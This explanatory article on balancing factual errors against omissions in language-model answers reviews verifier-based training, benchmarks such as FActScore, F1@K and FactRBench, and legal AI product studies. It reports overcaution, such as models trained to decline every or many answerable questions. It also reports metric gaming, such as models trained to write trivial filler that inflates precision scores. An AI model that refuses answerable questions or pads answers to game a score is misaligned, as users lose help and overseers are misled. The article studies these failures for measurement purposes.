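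Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0, which suits their main score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. An application would need the 75% threshold if a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a correct answer did good.

A verifier that wrongly rejects correct answers can do more damage in training than in a filter. Suppose a model earns 1 for an accepted answer, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for declining, and the verifier accepts only 45% of correct answers. Even when the model is certain of an answer, giving it earns 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1 on average, so a model trained on these verdicts would learn to decline every question. A filter with the same verifier would still let 45% of the correct answers through.

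When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple rule-based verifier, the trained model gave wrong answers to 3.6% of the questions and declined the rest, so it answered none correctly. *Checking the Checkers* found that rule-based verifiers often reject correct answers, which would explain this result.

### Training on examples

Developers can also turn verdicts into examples for the model to imitate. In knowledge probing, an established method, they ask the model a set of questions and then train it to decline the ones it got wrong. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) found in *Do I Really Know?* that this makes models decline many questions they used to answer correctly.

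The VeriFY method trains the model to test itself before it answers. In each example, the model gives a first answer, answers a related checking question separately, and then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question disagree, the model declines to answer at the end of the example. Some of these examples contain wrong answers, which the model might learn as facts. The "masked" version therefore excludes everything up to the last wrong answer from the learning signal.

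The table shows results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | VeriFY, not masked | 70.5% | 6.6% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | VeriFY, masked | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 55.5% | 40.5% | 4.0% |
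| Qwen2.5 3B | Knowledge probing | 33.5% | 5.7% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | VeriFY, not masked | 46.6% | 11.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | VeriFY, masked | 52.2% | 19.1% | 28.7% |

Knowledge probing removed the most errors from Qwen2.5 3B, but it also removed about 40% of that model's correct answers. The masked version of VeriFY lost far fewer correct answers but left more errors, so part of its advantage comes from being less strict. The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows for Gemma, where the two methods left about the same number of wrong answers and VeriFY's share of correct answers was six points higher.

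The excess caution was worse on unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Gemma trained with knowledge probing answered only about 42% of the questions it could get right. With VeriFY, it answered 70% to 82%, depending on the version.

Luo and colleagues trained models on examples of long answers. To make each example, they searched for support for each step of a model's reasoning, labelled the steps reliable or unreliable, and had GPT-5 rewrite the final answer using only the reliable ones. The model then learned to produce the labels and the shorter answer. For Qwen3-8B, the share of supported claims rose from 60.2% to 70.8% across the five benchmarks. Their measure of completeness, which compares the number of supported claims with the median for all models, fell from 79.4% to 73.1%.

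The best results came from a fairly lenient label, which counted a step as reliable if about 40% to 50% of its claims had support. With a 60% threshold, the answers lost too much useful content. Training the same model to decline whole questions worked much worse and reduced the completeness score to 32.1%.

### What training can do that a filter can't

Training can increase the number of correct claims, which a filter cannot do because it only keeps or removes what the model has written. In Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' main experiment, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 per answer while unsupported claims fell by half. In *TruthRL*, Llama 3.1 8B answered more questions correctly after training even though it declined more often. Part of that gain may come from practice on the same kind of question.

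Training also avoids a limit of filters that require support, which can keep only the claims that the available documents cover. The developer needs documents for the training prompts but not for every claim the model later makes, though this means that nobody has checked those later claims. Nearly half of the claims in the trained Qwen3-8B's biographies still had no support, so a developer may want a filter as well. A filter also makes it easier to change the balance between errors and omissions, because the developer can adjust its threshold, whereas the model may have to be trained again.

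The models in these experiments have between 2 and 70 billion parameters, and much stronger ones exist now. *TruthRL* covers the widest range of sizes. This table shows its results on CRAG with a reward of 0 for declining:

| Model | Correct, before and after training | Wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.1% → 38.1% | 45.4% → 16.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0% → 48.9% | 45.1% → 21.5% |
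| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0% → 50.4% | 38.4% → 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.2% → 58.2% | 27.1% → 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.5% → 57.9% | 26.4% → 17.3% |

The method reduced wrong answers at every model size, by 21 to 29 points in the smaller models but only about nine points in the two largest, which made fewer errors to begin with. The largest models also lost few correct answers, so these results give no sign that training makes larger models too cautious.

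It is less clear whether this holds for long answers, because the largest model in those experiments had only 14 billion parameters. With the all-or-nothing reward, that model's share of supported claims rose by about one point across Luo and colleagues' five benchmarks and didn't change on biographies. A current frontier model would start with far fewer errors, so training would probably remove fewer errors for each correct claim lost.

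## What answers leave out, in benchmarks and in products

Retention is fairly easy to measure, because the draft shows which correct claims an answer contained before the check. Completeness also depends on facts missing from the draft, so someone has to list the facts that a good answer needs. In the Marten example, there were eight by assumption. Real questions rarely come with such a list, and two good biographies of the same person can include quite different details.

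### A target number instead of a list

One solution is to replace the list with a number. F1@K, a score introduced in 2024 with the LongFact benchmark, assumes that a good answer contains K correct facts. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones:

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the usual name for completeness in benchmark papers. An answer with no supported claims scores 0.

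Suppose K is 10 and a draft has 20 correct claims and five wrong ones. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 100% and its F1@10 is 89%. A strict check then deletes all five wrong claims and ten of the correct ones. Precision rises to 100%, and recall stays at 100% because correct claims beyond the tenth don't count toward it. The answer now gets a perfect score, even though it has lost half of its correct content.

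The choice of K is also somewhat arbitrary. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that K is the median number of claims from a collection of models, so the standard depends on how much those models write. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, object that K is the same for every question. If K is 10, a complete answer to a question that needs four facts gets a recall of only 40%, while an answer that gives only 10 of the 40 facts a harder question needs gets 100%.

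### Lists compiled from other answers

FactRBench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has a list of reference facts for each of its 1,096 questions. For the 649 questions that are real requests to chatbots, they had four language models write answers, checked each claim against Google results and kept the supported ones. The other 447 questions came from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics, and their lists consist of facts from people's highly rated answers. Recall is the share of the list that a model's answer covers.

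The table shows five of the twelve models they tested:

| Model | Precision, all questions | Recall, lists from models' answers | Recall, lists from people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 77% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83% | 63% | 17% |
| Mistral 123B | 82% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 54% | 13% |

Recall depends heavily on the source of the list. GPT-4o helped write the first set of lists, which probably inflates its score there. The second set may be too demanding, because each list draws on about 2.8 human answers to a Reddit question on average. If those answers didn't overlap, a typical one would cover only about a third of the list. The two sets of questions also differ, so the source of the lists may not explain the whole gap.

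An answer can have high precision and still be poor. Llama 3.1 70B was asked why English wasn't the official language of the United States. Its answer was that English was the most widely spoken language but that the country had no official one, with no explanation of why. The answer had 100% precision and 34% recall.

Across the twelve models, though, precision and recall mostly rose together. Larger models in the same family generally did better on both, so these results don't suggest that a more accurate model must leave more out. The exceptions were small. Qwen2.5 32B was the most precise open model, but several less precise ones had higher recall.

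The lists from models' answers have a more serious weakness when used to measure how much true information a strict check removes. Liu and colleagues compiled them with a support-required rule, so they leave out any true fact that the web search couldn't confirm. If a filter later deletes that fact for the same reason, recall doesn't fall. The Odense claim in the Marten biography is this kind of fact.

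### Weighting facts by importance

An omitted birthplace usually matters less than an omitted profession. In April 2026, Jafari and colleagues proposed a recall score that takes this into account. They retrieve documents about the question, have a language model extract facts from them and merge near-duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic:

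importance = α × (relevance − 1)/4 + β × (salience − 1)/4

weighted recall = importance of the facts covered / importance of all the facts on the list

The weights α and β set how much each rating counts. With both at 1 and some invented ratings, a list of three facts about Marten might look like this:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
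| She led an expedition to Greenland | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| She was born in Aarhus | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |

An answer that omits any one of these facts has an ordinary recall of 67%. Its weighted recall is 83% if it omits her birthplace, but 56% if it omits her profession.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When every fact counted equally, recall was 3–11% on biographies, 30–44% on LongFact and 4–9% on LongForm, a set of requests based on web documents. The models covered a few highly important facts more reliably than the full list, so unweighted recall may make their omissions look worse than they are.

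The paper concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall, but its results are less clear. On LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. On biographies, precision was only 6–14%, mostly because the documents neither supported nor contradicted the claims. The lists averaged about 11 facts per person, so the documents probably covered only part of each life. As with FactRBench, gaps in the evidence affect both scores. A document that doesn't mention Odense can't be used to confirm the claim or to add the fact to the list.

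A scorer can measure completeness by listing the questions an answer should address instead of the facts it should contain. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (Choi, Yun and colleagues, 2026) splits a request into sub-questions and counts how many the answer fully addresses. On open-ended questions, this score had a correlation of 0.47 with human judgements of completeness, compared with 0.28 for the best of four earlier methods. The correlation depended on the scoring model and fell to 0.23 with GPT-5-mini.

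Measuring completeness by whether each sub-question is answered can miss both errors and lost detail. "She died in 1960" counts as an answer to "When did Marten die?" even though the date is wrong, so accuracy needs a separate score. If a filter deletes one of three claims that answer a sub-question, the completeness score doesn't change as long as a model judges the other two sufficient.

Omissions are easiest to count when the prompt lists the claims an answer must include. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) gave models a set of claims and told them to include every one and add nothing else. Even the best model managed this in no more than 30% of its answers. The paper describes the remaining 70% or more as hallucinating, but an answer also fails this test if its only fault is a missing claim. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude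 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The task tests whether a model can follow a list, whereas a model answering an ordinary question has to decide what to include.

### Trivial claims that raise precision

A model can get a high precision score by making claims that are almost impossible to get wrong. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a prompt that asked a model to repeat an obvious fact about the footballer Adil Rami in different words. The model answered that he was a professional football player, was part of a squad and played in a league.

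Researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write uninformative biographies. This raised its FActScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, from 54.0% to 83.0%. A version trained to repeat easy facts in different words scored 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a model from 2019 with very little factual knowledge, reached 82.2% with uninformative text.

Core is a filter that removes such claims before scoring. It first assigns each claim a weight:

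weight = −log(probability that the claim is true, given only some trivial facts)

For a biography, the trivial facts might be that the subject exists and is a person. A claim that almost certainly follows from them has a weight near 0. With natural logarithms, a claim with a 1% chance of being true has a weight of about 4.6. To remove repetition, Core then selects claims so that none implies another and their total weight is as large as possible. The final score is the share of the selected claims that the evidence supports.

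| Text from Mistral 7B | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Normal biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Uninformative biographies | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive biographies | 78.0% | 21.9% |

In another test, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in normal biographies false and then added filler. With enough filler, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did when Core was used.

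Core doesn't measure completeness, however. A biography whose only claim is that Marten led an expedition to Greenland in 1924 would still score 100%, because the claim is informative and true. Core can therefore detect padding, but it can't detect that a filter has deleted most of a good answer.

### Race data with a complete list of facts

In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) chose Formula 1 race tactics, a subject for which a program can list every fact that an explanation of a decision should include. Public timing data record each driver's tyres, pit stops and position, so the list can include facts such as the laps on which two rivals stopped and how much time one of them gained.

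Six large models received the data and explained decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The main test used 207 decisions. A language model extracted the claims, and a program compared them with the data. In this table, F1 is the same combination of precision and recall as before, but with a real list in place of K:

| Model | English: precision | English: recall | English: F1 | Portuguese: precision | Portuguese: recall | Portuguese: F1 |
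|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

In Portuguese, Grok had the highest precision but the lowest F1, because it left out more than half of the relevant facts. Its precision was only 0.001 higher than that of GPT-5.5, which came second on F1, and its F1 was only 0.009 below Gemini's. Santillana makes Grok's reversal in rank the central finding, but the differences are so small that a different sample could easily change the order.

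The gap in recall is more convincing. In Portuguese, recall ranged from 0.46 to 0.84, while precision ranged only from 0.82 to 0.89. Precision alone would therefore barely distinguish Claude's explanations, which averaged about 12 claims, from Grok's, which averaged about four.

In English, Grok made about nine claims per explanation and had the highest F1 of the six models, so its high precision in Portuguese doesn't show that it is terse in general. The English comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a content filter on the hosting platform blocked 71 of the English requests to Grok and DeepSeek, about a third of the total.

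Santillana also tested whether the models left facts out only because nobody had asked for them. A new prompt told five of the models to state every fact that the data supported. Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47:

| Model | Recall, ordinary prompt | Recall, prompt to cover everything |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.42 | 0.52 |
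| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 |

Most of the drop comes from Grok. Without it, the average would have fallen only from 0.55 to 0.52. It would be strange for a request for more facts to cut Grok's coverage by two thirds, so a scoring fault may be partly responsible. Santillana warns that when claim extraction fails, the program can record zero coverage without reporting an error. This once reversed a ranking until a rerun corrected it. Even so, the test shows that asking for completeness doesn't reliably produce it.

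Training worked much better. Three small models of one to seven billion parameters reached an F1 of about 0.98 after training on sample explanations, with precision of 0.99 and recall of 0.97. A program wrote the samples by inserting the key facts into templates, and the models learned to reproduce the templates. High precision and high recall are therefore compatible when the required facts are known in advance. It is unknown whether the models would do as well on questions that don't fit a template.

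The same pattern appeared in weather forecasts, where each record lists the temperature, wind, chance of rain and sky conditions. In English, DeepSeek had the lowest precision of five models (0.86) but easily the highest F1 (also 0.86), because the other four covered only about half of the facts.

Even the race data don't list everything worth mentioning. The program checks only certain types of fact. In one case, a model named a driver's teammate as "Verstappen" and described the effect on the championship, although neither detail was in the data. The program extracted neither claim, so the explanation got a perfect precision score.

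These comparisons are between models, and none of the explanations passed through a filter. Santillana did test a verifier in a separate experiment. A program listed the claims that the data contradicted and the relevant facts that were missing, and GPT-5.4-mini used the list to revise its explanation. Precision rose from 0.64 to 0.88. The abstract reports that recall improved too, but the paper gives no figure for it. This verifier could point out omissions because it had a complete list of the relevant facts, whereas an ordinary verifier has only the claims in the draft and the passages from a search.

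### Legal research tools in 2024

Researchers who study a finished product usually see only its final answers. For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 legal questions to three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States. All three products retrieve documents and write an answer with citations. The researchers registered the questions in advance and graded the answers by hand.

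They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. An incomplete answer was a refusal, an irrelevant reply or a correct answer without citations for its main points. Accurate answers were correct and properly cited. The last column below excludes incomplete answers:

| Product | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers |
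|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | March–April | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | May | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | March–April | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 | About half |

Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate, similar to that of Lexis+ AI and much lower than that of Westlaw's tool, largely because it answered less. It gave incomplete answers to most questions, and when it gave a direct, cited answer, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw's tool. Emptied answers similarly raised the success rate of conformal filtering.

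Magesh and colleagues attribute the many incomplete answers to the product's documents, which are only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. The other two products also search cases and statutes. The likely cause here is poor coverage rather than a strict verifier. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

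"Incomplete" also has a narrower meaning here than it does for a biography with missing facts. Magesh and colleagues counted a partly correct answer as correct even if it didn't fully address the question. An answer that mentioned one of three relevant exceptions to a rule could count as accurate. The 18%, 25% and 62% figures therefore don't measure how much useful information was missing from the answers the products did give.

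The results are also more than two years old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the few studies of legal AI as snapshots of particular tools and tasks, so their rates are hard to apply to other uses.

### A later test on state laws

A more recent Stanford study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), measures omissions better. It tested tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis that compare laws across all 50 states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state allows people to keep their benefits while starting a business. The reference list came from the US Department of Labor, whose lawyers spend more than six months compiling it.

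Here, recall is the share of provisions on the official list that a tool found, and precision is the share of its "yes" answers that matched the list. STARA is a research tool that some of the study's authors helped develop.

| System | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Westlaw AI | 50% | 91% | 58% |
| Lexis+ AI | 69% | 29% | 64% |
| STARA | 76% | 87% | 83% |
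| STARA, after correcting the list | 94% | 89% | 92% |

Lexis+ AI was more precise than Westlaw AI but missed 71% of the provisions. A lawyer who relied on its survey would see few wrong entries and might not realise how many states were missing. Westlaw AI missed only 9%, but half of the provisions it reported weren't on the list. Its search box accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question, which may have hurt its results.

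Afane and colleagues tested the same Lexis product on 24 questions, comparing a survey of all the states with requests covering three at a time. With the smaller requests, half of the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. The relevant laws were the same in both cases, so at least some of the errors came from how the product handled a broad request. The researchers conclude that it favoured speed over completeness.

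The official list had gaps too. STARA reported 181 provisions that weren't on it, and a manual review found that 135 were real. The department's lawyers had missed these 135, often because a state used unusual wording or placed the rule in a definition. Correcting the list raised STARA's precision from 76% to 94%.

Afane and colleagues didn't correct the scores of the commercial products in the same way. In a sample of three questions, three of Lexis+ AI's eight apparent errors were actually correct, as were five of Westlaw AI's 47. The true precision of Lexis+ AI may therefore be noticeably higher than 69%. The figures also don't show whether either company's products have improved since 2024, because the tools, questions and scoring were different.

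### What operators can set and users can't see

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have published little about how their products check answers. Magesh and colleagues quote LexisNexis as saying that every prompt goes through at least five "crucial checkpoints", and Thomson Reuters as referring to "checks and balances". Readers can't tell from these descriptions whether a check can delete a claim, what evidence it requires or how often it rejects a correct answer.

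AWS does document Bedrock's threshold and the option to block a failing response or only report it. But the threshold alone isn't enough to work out how many correct answers the check blocks, because that also depends on the drafts and the documents. Someone using an application built on Bedrock may not know any of these settings. The fixed message they see in place of a blocked response doesn't identify which claim failed or whether it was true.

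If a system deletes individual claims and edits the remaining text to read smoothly, the user may not notice that anything is missing. A missing fact could have been absent from the documents, overlooked by the search, left out by the model or removed by the verifier, and the final answer looks the same in all four cases. The audit of Reddit Answers likewise could check the claims that users saw but not any that the product had already removed.

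To find out how much the verifier removes, a researcher needs the draft, the verdicts and the final answer to the same question. Bedrock's customers can use the report-only setting to get these without blocking anything. A person could then review the responses that would have failed at each threshold and count how many were correct.
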